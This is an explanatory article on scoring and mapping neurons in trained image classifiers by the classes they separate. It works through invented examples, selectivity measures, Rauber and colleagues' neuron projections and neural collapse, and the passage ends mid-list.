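# Grouping neurons in a trained classifier by the classes they separate, and using the groups to improve network design

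## Neurons, activations and classes in a trained classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits, or "truck", "bird" and "airplane". For more than a decade, image classifiers have usually been artificial neural networks, which are large collections of simple computing units called neurons. A training procedure adjusts the neurons' numerical settings until the network gives the right class for most of a set of labelled images. Nobody chooses which classes a particular neuron should respond to, but after training, many neurons respond more strongly to some classes than to others. Designers have tried to use these differences to improve their networks.

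In 2016, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues drew the neurons of a trained classifier as points on a plane, with neurons of similar activity close together (*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*). In a network trained on photographs of house numbers, they found groups of neurons "with apparently related discriminative roles". They proposed using such pictures as feedback for network designers.

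### From pixels to class probabilities

The neurons of a network sit in layers. The first layer holds the pixel values of the image, the last gives the answer, and the layers between them are the hidden layers. A neuron in a hidden layer takes the numbers that the previous layer put out, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with one further number, the bias:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + …

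An activation function then turns *z* into the neuron's output. Most of the networks discussed here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). For example, a neuron with two inputs, weights 1 and −2, and bias 0.5 outputs 1.5 for inputs 3 and 1, because *z* = 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. For inputs 1 and 2, *z* = 1 − 4 + 0.5 = −2.5, so the neuron outputs 0. The neuron's output for an image is called its activation for that image. After a ReLU, activations are never negative and are often zero. A neuron that outputs zero on every input is called a dead neuron.

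The last layer has one neuron per class and usually ends in a softmax function, which converts the class scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

The training procedure gives the network labelled images and computes a penalty for each, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example above, the penalty is 0.41 if the correct class is the first and 2.41 if it is the third. The procedure then shifts every weight and bias slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. It does not change the number of layers or the number of neurons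 in each layer. The designer chooses these before training starts, and longer training does not correct a poor choice.

Even a modest network has so many weights and biases that a designer would learn very little from reading them one by one. One of the two designs that Rauber and colleagues trained takes a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which is 3,072 numbers, and passes it through four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each to an output layer of ten. All its layers are fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives every activation of the layer before, so the network has about six million weights and biases.

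### Why a filter counts as one neuron

Their other design was a convolutional network, the type that most research on neuron groups examines. A neuron in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small window of the image, and the layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to every window. In the first layer of this design, a filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights and a bias, and the layer applies it at roughly a thousand positions. The results form a grid of numbers, called a channel or activation map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the image.

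Rauber and colleagues describe a filter as a single neuron that the layer replicates across the image by sharing its parameters. It makes sense to count the whole filter, together with its output channel, as one neuron rather than counting each of those thousand positions, because the copies have identical weights and so respond to the same pattern in different places. A designer can also add or remove only a whole filter, not one of its copies. Counted this way, the first convolutional layer in Rauber and colleagues' network has 32 neurons rather than some 30,000. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, likewise treat a single channel as the convolutional counterpart of a single neuron, though their framework also allows other units, such as a weighted sum of several neurons.

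A filter gives a whole map for each image, while a neuron in a fully connected layer gives one number. To treat both kinds of layer the same way, Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, average the map over all positions. This discards location. In a map with four positions, for example, a filter that finds its pattern strongly in one corner, with activations 8, 0, 0 and 0, has the same average as a filter with a weak response of 2 everywhere. Keeping every position as a separate number preserves location but brings back the 30,000 numbers. Rauber and colleagues did not face this choice because they took activations only from the fully connected layers of their convolutional networks.

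### The activation table

When *N* images are run through a network, and each of the *D* neurons in a layer has one activation per image, the layer's activations form an *N* × *D* table with one row per image and one column per neuron. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define a layer's representation as this table in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks.

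A row holds the layer's entire output for one image. In a plain chain of layers, the later layers receive nothing else, so two images with identical rows must get identical predictions. Comparing rows therefore measures how similarly the network treats different images at that depth. A column records one neuron's activations over all the images, so comparing columns measures how similarly neurons behave. Rauber and colleagues set these out as two separate tasks. They knew of earlier maps of images drawn from hidden activations, but of no earlier map of neurons.

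The order of the columns for a hidden layer carries no information, because shuffling the layer's neurons, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Neurons in adjacent columns are therefore no more related than neurons in distant ones, and any grouping has to come from the activation values. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the output layer differs because each of its columns belongs to a known class.

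The class labels of the images are in a separate list, with one label for each row of the table. An analyst can group neurons by comparing columns without using the labels, then use them to check whether the groups are related to classes. An analyst can also use the labels from the start, by averaging each neuron's activations over the images of each class. Class-related groups are more surprising when they result from the first method, because nothing in that method favours them.

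The tables vary widely in size. For their pictures, Rauber and colleagues used 2,000 test images per dataset, and the last hidden layer of their convolutional network has 512 neurons, which gives about a million entries. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, used 50,000 photographs and selected layers of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier with 1,000 classes. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a table with a layer's 2,048 neurons as rows and about two million inputs as columns, or about four billion entries. Each entry in that table is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. This saves space but discards the strength of the response, so a neuron that is barely active on one class and very active on another looks the same on both.

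### What a designer wants from the table

A designer whose network performs badly usually has only a few summary numbers to work from. On the house-number photographs, the fully connected network of Rauber and colleagues classified 77.38% of the test images correctly, and their convolutional network 93.76%. These accuracies rank the two designs but don't show which layer is too narrow, or which classes the weaker network lacks the neurons to separate. On the study's project page, Utrecht University's *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, the researchers ask "what to do?" when a network does not work.

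*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes CNNVis, a visual tool for inspecting networks. The team built it over a year with six deep-learning researchers, three of them co-authors. Standard software showed these researchers the training loss and the gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust weights), but not what role each neuron played for the different categories of image. They designed networks mostly by trial and error, and a single trial on a large dataset could take days or weeks. One researcher said that even after recognising that a network has too many parameters for its data, "it is hard to decide which layer to narrow down or remove".

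Knowing which neurons separate which classes would help a designer decide whether to change the width of a layer, the number of layers, the training images or the penalty that training minimises. A class that few neurons separate from its neighbours is a likely source of errors. Neurons that separate the same classes may be redundant, and a layer full of them is probably wider than it needs to be.

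Drawing any of these answers from the table requires an assumption. Liu and colleagues "assume that neurons with similar activations have similar roles," which is a reasonable starting point but can fail. An activation records how a neuron responds to the image, while the neuron's effect on the prediction depends on the weights that later layers give it, which the table doesn't include. Two neurons could have identical columns while the next layer gives one a large positive weight and the other a weight of zero. Melander and colleagues make the more general objection that a unit's contribution combines its sensitivity to the input with its effect on the output, and that analysing activations covers only the first. They add that a highly active neuron may be lowering the score of the predicted class. A designer therefore needs evidence from outside the table to conclude that a neuron active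 on trucks is needed for recognising them.

### Five invented neurons

In a small example, a layer has five neurons, P, Q, R, S and T, and six images pass through it, two from each of the classes A, B and C. The numbers below are invented and simple enough to check by hand.

| Image | Class | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
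| 3 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A neuron's response profile is a list of its average activation on each class. In CNNVis, Liu and colleagues compute this list for every neuron, mainly to save time. With ten classes and 50,000 training images, it reduces each neuron's record from 50,000 numbers to ten. P averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 over the two images of class A and zero over each of the other two classes, so its profile is (1.5, 0, 0). Q has the same profile, R has (2, 0, 0), S has (0, 2, 2) and T has (1, 1, 1).

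P and Q have identical profiles, although they are never active on the same image. Perhaps P responds to one style of A and Q to another. Averaging over a class removes that difference, so a method that compares profiles will group P and Q together, while one that compares whole columns may well keep them apart. R's highest activation is lower than that of P or Q, but its profile has a higher peak because it responds equally to both images of A.

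S is inactive on A and equally active on B and C. Whether it has one role or two depends on what the classes depict. Oikarinen and colleagues use a similar toy case in which a neuron is active on dogs and cats but no other animals, and the word "pet" describes it perfectly. If B and C were cats and lorries, S would be a candidate for a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. T has the same activation on every image, so its activation carries no information about the class, even though its average over all six images is higher than that of P, Q or R.

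Some of the five neurons are redundant, but you can't tell this from any one neuron's profile. On each of these six images, R equals two thirds of P + Q, and S equals 2 − R. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum plus a bias, so it could reproduce anything it gets from R, S and T by using P and Q with different weights and a different bias. The relation might not hold on a seventh image, so whether a neuron counts as redundant depends on which images are in the table.

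Images 3 to 6 all have the row (0, 0, 0, 2, 1), so in a plain chain of layers no choice of later weights can separate B from C. All five neurons are active on at least some images, and three respond only to class A, but none distinguishes B from C.

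## Scoring how well one neuron separates the classes

A discriminative score is any number that measures how well one neuron's activation separates a given class from the others. Researchers use many such scores, and a neuron can score near the top of the range on one and near the bottom on another. The five invented neurons P, Q, R, S and T illustrate why.

### Comparing class averages

The class selectivity index needs nothing but a neuron's response profile. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from similar indices in neuroscience. If *m*₁ is the neuron's mean activation on its strongest class and *m*₂ is its mean over all the other classes, the index is

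(*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

For a filter, the index uses the average of the activation map. The index is 0 if the neuron has the same mean on every class, and 1 if it is active on only one class. P, Q and R all score 1; for P, the calculation is (1.5 − 0)/(1.5 + 0). S averages 2 on its strongest class, B (tied with C), and 1 across the other two classes, so it scores (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3. T scores 0. A dead neuron would give 0/0, so *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the result 0.

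P gets the same index as R, although P fires on only half of class A and R fires on all of it. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, an artificial neuron that is active on a single image out of a class of 100 and also scores 1. The paper also constructs the opposite case, a neuron with high activations on everything and slightly higher ones on one class. Class means of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, give an index of only 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06, even if every image of the favoured class activates the neuron more than any other image does. The high baseline greatly lowers the index but doesn't harm the network, because the next layer can subtract it with its bias.

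The index also underrates S, which is as useful to the next layer as R. S distinguishes class A by being inactive on it, but the index only measures how much the class with the highest mean stands out. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low score.

Leavitt and Morcos kept the index despite this weakness because it resembles many other measures, is easy to compute, and is differentiable. Because it is differentiable, a training procedure can raise or lower it directly.

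### Measuring information about the class

Mutual information measures how much an observer who sees the neuron's output learns about the class. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, compute it as

*I*(*T*; *Y*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *Y*)

where *T* is the neuron's output, *Y* is the class, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy of an output that takes each value *t* with probability *p*(*t*) is −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*) bits. *H*(*T* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the class is known. The calculation requires sorting the activations into a few bins. For ReLU neurons, Amjad and colleagues used two bins, zero and above zero, because finer bins made no significant difference to most of their results. The score then depends only on whether the neuron fires.

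R fires on a third of the images, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. Knowing the class removes all of this uncertainty, so R's mutual information with the class is 0.92 bits. P fires on one image in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Knowing that an image belongs to A doesn't determine whether P fires, so an average of 0.33 bits of uncertainty remains once the class is known, and P's mutual information is 0.32 bits. S scores 0.92 and T scores 0. Unlike the index, mutual information ranks R above P and gives S the same score as R.

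With only two bins, though, a neuron that always fires gets a score of 0, however much more strongly it fires on one class. Another problem appears when there are many classes. Suppose that a network has 1,000 equally common classes and one neuron fires on every image of one class and on nothing else. Its mutual information is about 0.011 bits, because the neuron is silent nearly all the time. A neuron that fires on 500 of the classes gets a full bit. To credit the first kind of neuron, Amjad and colleagues propose Kullback–Leibler selectivity. For each class, it measures how far the distribution of the neuron's output on that class differs from its distribution over all images, and it keeps the largest of these values:

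max over classes *y* of Σ *p*(*t* | *y*) log₂ [*p*(*t* | *y*) / *p*(*t*)]

The neuron that picks out a single class now scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while the neuron that fires on half of the classes still scores 1 bit.

These scores are only safe to compare within a layer. In networks trained on handwritten digits, Amjad and colleagues found that both scores generally rise towards the later layers. They attribute this to neurons in early layers carrying general features, which reveal the class only when several neurons are read together. An early neuron with a low score may therefore be necessary, but it will fall near the bottom of a list that ranks the neurons of all layers together.

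The choice of score can reverse a conclusion about a whole network. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks with and without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each neuron during training, lowered the filters' class selectivity index but raised their mutual information with the class. A designer who looked only at the index would think the filters had become less informative.

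### Precision and coverage

Precision is based on the images that activate a neuron most, rather than on average activations. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images with the highest activations for each neuron and asked people what the images had in common. The researchers counted a neuron as an object detector if more than 75% of its 60 images showed the same kind of object. Gale and colleagues measure precision without human raters, as the share of a neuron's top 100 images that belong to the most common class among them.

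Precision doesn't account for the images below the cut. P looks precise because its highest activation is on an image of class A, even though it doesn't fire on another image of A. Coverage, the share of a class's images on which the neuron fires, includes these misses. For class A, it is 50% for P and 100% for R. But high coverage alone doesn't show that a neuron separates the classes, since T fires on 100% of every class. Coverage has to be read together with the false-alarm rate, the share of the other classes' images on which the neuron fires, which is 0% for R and 100% for T.

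Gale and colleagues combine the two requirements in top-class selectivity, the share of a class's images that activate the neuron more than any image from another class does. R scores 100%, P 50%, and S and T 0%. The test is severe because one mislabelled image with a very high activation can bring an otherwise excellent neuron's score close to zero.

### Importance from randomized trees

Rauber and colleagues took their score from a standard method for selecting useful variables. For each class, they measured how much each neuron helps tell that class from all the others, such as the digit 8 from the other digits. The method builds decision trees, which sort images through a series of tests on single neurons, such as whether R's activation is above 1. A good test splits a mixed set of images into two less mixed ones. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, which for two categories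 is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the images that belong to the class. It is 0 for a pure set and 0.5 for an even mixture.

A neuron's importance is the total fall in impurity from the tests that use it, averaged over many trees. Each fall is weighted by the share of images that reach the test (Louppe, 2014, *Understanding Random Forests*). In an extremely randomized tree, the algorithm draws some neurons at random for each test, gives each a random threshold, and keeps the pair that reduces impurity most.

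The invented table is small enough to work out the importances exactly. To keep the arithmetic short, each test here uses one neuron, drawn at random from those that still vary among the remaining images. The first task is to separate A from B and C. A third of the images belong to A, so the impurity starts at 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.444. A first test on R or S removes all of it. A first test on P isolates only image 1, which removes 0.178 and leaves 0.267 for a second test on Q, R or S. The calculations for B and C give identical results. Each starts from the same impurity as A, but no series of tests can remove more than 0.111, because no neuron distinguishes B from C.

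| Neuron | Importance for A | Importance for B, and for C | Either, divided by the highest for that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q, each | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.43 |
| R and S, each | 0.156 | 0.039 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each class, Rauber and colleagues normalise the neurons' scores to run from 0 to 1. They then assign each neuron to the class on which its normalised score is highest. In their discriminative neuron map, the class determines the neuron's colour and the score determines the colour's strength. They warn that a strongly coloured neuron may still have little absolute discriminative power.

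The last column of the table shows how that can happen. R's normalised score is 1 for A, which it separates perfectly, and also 1 for B, which it cannot tell from C. The score for B means only that no other neuron in the layer separates B better. Dividing by the total for each class instead of the highest value would produce the same tie. A designer who saw only normalised scores would conclude that the layer separates B as well as it separates A, so the raw importances, or the trees' accuracy on each task, are worth checking too. S's raw importance is highest for A, a class on which it never fires, so a neuron's assigned class need not be one that activates it.

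### Why near-duplicates share the credit

The importances for A in the table add up to 0.444, which is all the impurity there was to remove. Louppe proves that with unlimited data and fully grown trees, the importances always add up to the information that all the variables together contain about the class. Adding a copy of a variable adds no information, so the copy has to take its importance from the existing variables. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) also points out that this can change the importance of variables that have no copy. R and S carry the same information about the classes, so they count as copies of each other. Without S in the layer, R's importance for A would be 0.237 instead of 0.156, with no change in R itself.

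Adding copies of a variable to the data can greatly lower its importance score. Louppe studied the task of recognising a digit from the seven bars of a calculator-style display, each of which is on or off. One bar had the highest importance of the seven, but it had the lowest once the data contained five or more copies of it. A variable that carries useful information can therefore score low because other variables carry the same information.

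Near-duplicate variables do not always get equal importance. If the algorithm compares several candidates at each test and keeps the best, it may never choose a slightly noisy copy of a perfect variable. In Louppe's example, the copy then gets an importance of zero, although it would be almost as good on its own. Whether a neuron appears useful therefore depends partly on how many candidates the algorithm is set to compare at each test.

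This affects neuron groups because their members have similar activations. A neuron in a large group will tend to score lower than an isolated neuron that carries the same information. The weakest colours could then appear where the layer has the most neurons for a class.

Even an uninformative neuron is unlikely to score exactly zero. Louppe generated 120 random samples with five variables unrelated to the outcome, and none had an importance near zero. Variables with many distinct values scored nearly three times as high as one with only two values, because they offer more ways to fit the samples by chance. Activations also take many distinct values, so small differences in importance between neurons are not very reliable.

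Unlike every score that examines neurons one at a time, the trees can credit neurons that are informative only in combination. Suppose an image belongs to a class exactly when one of two neurons is on and the other is off. If all four combinations are equally common, each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the class. The trees still credit both neurons, because a test on the second becomes informative after a test on the first.

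### How much the common scores overstate selectivity

Gale and colleagues compared several of these scores on AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly and averaged each score over the neurons they selected from each layer.

| Layer of AlexNet | Class selectivity index | Precision, top 100 images | Top-class selectivity |
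|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 0.49 | 9.6% | below 0.25% |
| First fully connected layer | 0.84 | 12.1% | below 0.25% |
| Second fully connected layer | 0.85 | 15.4% | below 0.25% |

A layer can have a high average index even when many of its neurons respond to more than one class. When Gale and colleagues recomputed the index using each neuron's second-strongest class, the layer's average only fell from 0.85 to 0.83. One neuron scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top 100 images was orangutans, at 14%.

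The large number of classes explains most of this. If a neuron has a mean activation of 1 on 100 of the 1,000 classes and 0 on the rest, *m*₂ is 99/999, or about 0.1, and the index is 0.82 for any one of the 100 classes. S was equally active on two of three classes and scored only 1/3, but a neuron equally active on two of 1,000 classes scores 0.998. So an index measured on a ten-class dataset can't be compared with one measured on ImageNet, the photograph collection AlexNet was trained on.

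Precision can also be misleading, because a neuron can score highly while responding to only a small part of a class. The neuron with the highest precision in AlexNet's first fully connected layer looks like a Monarch butterfly detector, since Monarchs appear in 95 of its top 100 images and in 59 of its top 60. However, the data contain about 1,240 correctly classified Monarch photographs, so those 59 are less than 5% of the class. The neuron's most common activation on a Monarch is zero. Since the network recognises all of these butterflies, it must use other neurons for most of them.

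Top-class scores can also mislead. Each of AlexNet's output neurons belongs to one class by design, but their average top-class selectivity is only about 5% before the softmax and about 80% after it. The output neuron for goldfinches scores 8.4% before the softmax, although almost all goldfinch photographs activate it more than most other photographs do. A measure that gives such low scores to the output neurons of a working classifier is a poor guide to whether hidden neurons are useful. Gale and colleagues accept that the measure is too narrow and call for better ones. The evidence against the index and precision is stronger, because the butterfly and maypole neurons don't do what their scores suggest. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) attributes some of the disagreement about whether selective neurons matter to differences in how researchers measured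 selectivity.

In a smaller comparison, *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) applied four scores to a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. The scores also differed in how many neurons they marked as selective. When each position of a filter's map was scored separately, an index of the same kind as the class selectivity index marked up to 20% of the positions as selective for faces, while the other three scores marked at most 3%. When whole filters were scored, *d*′, which divides the difference between two means by the spread of the activations, marked the most, up to 35%. Averaging a filter's map to get one number gave fewer selective filters than taking its maximum. No score closely matched a ranking based on switching filters off. But simple classifiers trained on the activations of 96 filters distinguished individual faces about equally well, whichever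 score was used to choose the filters. So the scores may select different sets of filters that still carry similar information.

### A neuron can help without detecting the whole class

The butterfly neuron is a bad butterfly detector, but it can still help the network recognise butterflies. When it fires very strongly, the photograph is almost certainly of a Monarch. The next layer can combine that evidence with evidence from other neurons. For example, P and Q each miss half of class A, but a later neuron that adds their outputs detects the class perfectly.

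Rauber and colleagues found a neuron like P in their network for house numbers. Neuron 460 is strongly associated with the digit 3, but it responds mainly to threes on a light background, not a dark one. It also fires strongly on an image of a 5 that looks like a 3. Despite its incomplete coverage and imperfect precision, it still separates many threes from other digits.

A neuron may also help identify a class by detecting part of the scene. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single neuron reduced accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels, where detecting beds is important, by more than 10%. A score built around one class would describe a bed detector poorly, because the neuron responds to several kinds of room.

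The choice of score therefore depends on what the designer is deciding. A designer checking whether a layer has any neurons that help with a class can accept partial detectors, which mutual information or tree importance will find. A designer who plans to keep one neuron for a class and remove the others needs to know that neuron's coverage and false-alarm rate.

### Neurons without a consistent preference

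All the scores so far give every active neuron a strongest class, even one with no clear preference. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, try to remove such neurons before anyone interprets them. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, they divide the 99th percentile of its activations (the value that only 1% of images exceed) by the median, and keep the neuron if the ratio is above 10. The ratio uses no class labels, so it can only show that a few images activate the neuron far more than a typical image does. This test would reject S, whose 99th percentile and median are both 2, even though S separates class A perfectly.

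To check whether the images that activate a neuron most strongly have anything in common, Ji and colleagues crop the part of each image that activates the neuron, group similar crops, and use a model that matches images with text to describe each group. They then generate new images from each description and measure its activation rate, which is the share of new images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images did. This rate measures coverage for a visual concept instead of a class. For one neuron, the method produced two descriptions. Images of a "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98, while images of small round beards had a rate of only 0.26, so the second description was probably wrong.

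On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, against 58% for the best earlier method. Part of that gap arises because Ji and colleagues discard descriptions with below-average rates before computing the final figure. Without this verification step, the rate was 73%, still well above the earlier methods. Leaving out neuron selection lowered the rate from 86% to 78%. Moving the threshold anywhere between 4 and 12 changed it by less than one percentage point.

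## Mapping neurons by correlated activity

A discriminative score describes one neuron at a time, so a list of scores doesn't show whether the ten best neurons for the digit 8 all do the same thing. Rauber and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of neurons in a layer behaves and drew the result as a map. They calculated the neurons' positions without class labels and added the classes afterwards as colours, so the map shows whether neurons with similar activity also separate the same class.

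### How to draw the map

The procedure starts from the activation table of one layer, in which each neuron has a column of 2,000 numbers, one for each randomly chosen test image. For each pair of neurons, Rauber and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation coefficient *r*, which measures how closely two columns follow a straight-line relation. If two neurons have activations *a* and *b* on an image, and averages *ā* and *b̄* over all the images,

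*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*b* − *b̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*b* − *b̄*)²]

where each sum runs over the images. A value of 1 means that the two columns rise and fall together in exact proportion, −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation. The dissimilarity between the two neurons is

*d* = 1 − |*r*|

This is 0 for a perfect positive or negative correlation and 1 for no correlation. Ignoring the sign makes sense in a classifier because the next layer can reverse a neuron's signal with a negative weight, so two neurons with exactly opposite activity give that layer the same information.

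A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs. Rauber and colleagues used metric multidimensional scaling (MDS) to turn the dissimilarities between paired neurons into a picture. MDS represents each neuron as a point on a plane, with positions chosen to make the distances between points match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. A common measure of the mismatch is raw stress, the sum over all pairs of (*d* − *D*)², where *d* is the dissimilarity and *D* is the distance on the plane. The resulting picture is called a neuron projection, and only the distances in it are meaningful, not the axes.

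Rauber and colleagues mapped images with a different method, t-SNE, which aims to keep each point's nearest neighbours close and gives less weight to long distances. Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025), in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, put t-SNE and MDS at opposite ends of a spectrum, because MDS aims to fit every pairwise distance. Rauber and colleagues chose MDS for the neurons because they wanted to show the overall pattern of similarity, and because in preliminary experiments it gave a more coherent arrangement of the neurons that separate a particular class. The second reason slightly weakens the claim that the layout is independent of the classes. The MDS calculation uses no labels, but the researchers knew how the classes would look when they chose it.

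The last step is to colour the neurons. To study a single class, Rauber and colleagues shaded each neuron by its tree-based score for that class. The discriminative neuron map shows all the classes at once and colours each neuron by its assigned class.

### The five invented neurons on the map

P and Q both respond only to class A, but never to the same image. Each has an average activation of 0.5. P's deviation from that average is 2.5 on image 1 and −0.5 on the other five images, while Q's is 2.5 on image 2 and −0.5 on the other five. The products of their deviations sum to −1.5, and each neuron's squared deviations sum to 7.5, so *r* = −1.5/7.5 = −0.2. The distance between them is 0.8, near the maximum of 1.

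R and S have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 0, so they share one point on the map, although R fires for class A and S fires for everything else. T has the same activation on every image, so its deviations are all zero and the formula gives 0/0. Its correlation with any other neuron is undefined, so it can't be placed on the map. Neither can a dead neuron, which an analyst has to remove before drawing the map.

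| Distance 1 − \|*r*\| | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Q | | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| R | | | 0 |

All four of these neurons have their highest raw importance for class A, yet P and Q lie at opposite ends of the map. With more classes, neurons that split a class in this way can be even farther apart than neurons that respond to different classes. For example, with ten equally common classes, two neurons that each fire at a constant level on a different half of one class are 0.95 apart, while two that each fire on the whole of a different class are 0.89 apart. So neurons that respond to the same class are close together only if they also respond similarly to individual images.

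Correlations between pairs also miss some redundancy. R is an exact weighted sum of P and Q, but the map shows it at a moderate distance from both.

### The maps of handwritten digits and house numbers

Rauber and colleagues trained both designs on the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (the house-number photographs) and CIFAR-10. The convolutional design has four convolutional layers, then two fully connected hidden layers. Both designs use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training.

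| Dataset | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Best result cited in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.52% | 99.62% | 99.79% |
| SVHN | 77.38% | 93.76% | 98.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.91% | 79.19% | 91.78% |

*Accuracy on test images*

The neuron maps show the last hidden layer of the convolutional network. Before colouring, the map of the network trained on MNIST shows only some ill-defined clumps. When Rauber and colleagues coloured the neurons by how well they separate the digit 8 from the other digits, the best ones were next to each other. In the same layer before training, with random weights, the best neurons for 8 were scattered across the map. The other nine digits gave similar results. Rauber and colleagues concluded that training creates sets of closely related neurons "which work together in the classification task".

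On SVHN, the discriminative neuron map has compact clusters of colour. Rauber and colleagues wrote that the whole set of neurons can be "(almost) partitioned into groups with related discriminative roles". Neuron 460, the partial detector of threes, has the colour of class 3. To see which images activate it, Rauber and colleagues returned to the image projection, where each point is an image, and coloured the points by the neuron's activation. Most digit classes form two clusters each in that projection, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds (a finding that led them to change the training images). Neuron 460 is active on only the light-background cluster of threes, a limit that its colour on the neuron map doesn't show.

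These results come from only three datasets, all consisting of very small images in ten classes, and the published neuron maps cover only MNIST and SVHN. Because the researchers left out the convolutional layers, the maps don't show whether filters form similar groups. The researchers also judged the groups by eye rather than running a clustering algorithm on the neurons, and they didn't report how many groups there were or how many neurons fit into none.

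For image projections, they reported the neighbourhood hit, which is the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours that belong to its own class. On SVHN test images, it was 67% for the last hidden layer of the fully connected network and 85% for that of the convolutional network. They could have used the same measure on the coloured neurons to quantify what they meant by "almost".

### How much of the agreement is guaranteed

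A neuron's position and colour are both computed from the same column of activations, so they can't be independent. If two neurons have a correlation of 1 or −1, any threshold on one splits the images exactly as some threshold on the other does, so the two are equally good at separating any given class.

For weaker correlations, a standard inequality sets limits. Give each image a label of 1 if it shows an 8 and 0 if it doesn't, and let *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ be the correlations of two neurons with this label. The correlation *r* between the neurons must then lie between

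*ρ*₁*ρ*₂ − √[(1 − *ρ*₁²)(1 − *ρ*₂²)] and *ρ*₁*ρ*₂ + √[(1 − *ρ*₁²)(1 − *ρ*₂²)]

If both neurons have a correlation of 0.9 with the label, *r* is at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62, so they are at most 0.38 apart. If both have a correlation of 0.5, *r* can be anything from −0.5 to 1, and the neurons can be as far apart as the measure allows. P and Q each have a correlation of 0.63 with class A, and their *r* is −0.2, the lowest value the inequality allows.

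So neurons that are very good at separating 8s have to lie close together, however they became good at it. The tree-based score isn't a correlation, but a neuron that scores very highly will often also correlate highly with the label.

The untrained network is the control for this problem. With the same images, distance measure and score, it produced scattered points, so the method doesn't draw a group for the digit 8 in every layer. But the control doesn't show that training did more than make individual neurons better at separating 8s. In a layer with random weights, even the best neurons for 8 are probably weak separators, and the inequality allows weak separators to be far apart. Once training has made them strong, the inequality requires them to be close together. The same contrast would appear if each neuron had learned to detect 8s independently of the others.

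Another result from the study fits this explanation. In the fully connected network for MNIST, the last hidden layer had a neighbourhood hit of 84% before training and 98% after, compared with 89% for the raw pixels. Even with random weights, the layer therefore kept most of the information about the digits, but that information was probably spread thinly over many neurons.

Neither map is enough to show that the neurons in a group "work together". Neurons in the same layer of these networks are not connected to one another, and neither correlation nor colour measures a neuron's effect on the prediction. Two neurons in a group could be cooperating, or one could be duplicating the other.

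### Neural collapse

Four years after the neuron maps, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found a general reason to expect class-related activity in the last hidden layer. They trained 480 convolutional networks of three types on seven datasets, including MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and continued training after the networks classified practically all of the training images correctly. During this late phase, the activations of the last hidden layer moved towards a very simple arrangement, which the researchers called neural collapse. It has four parts:

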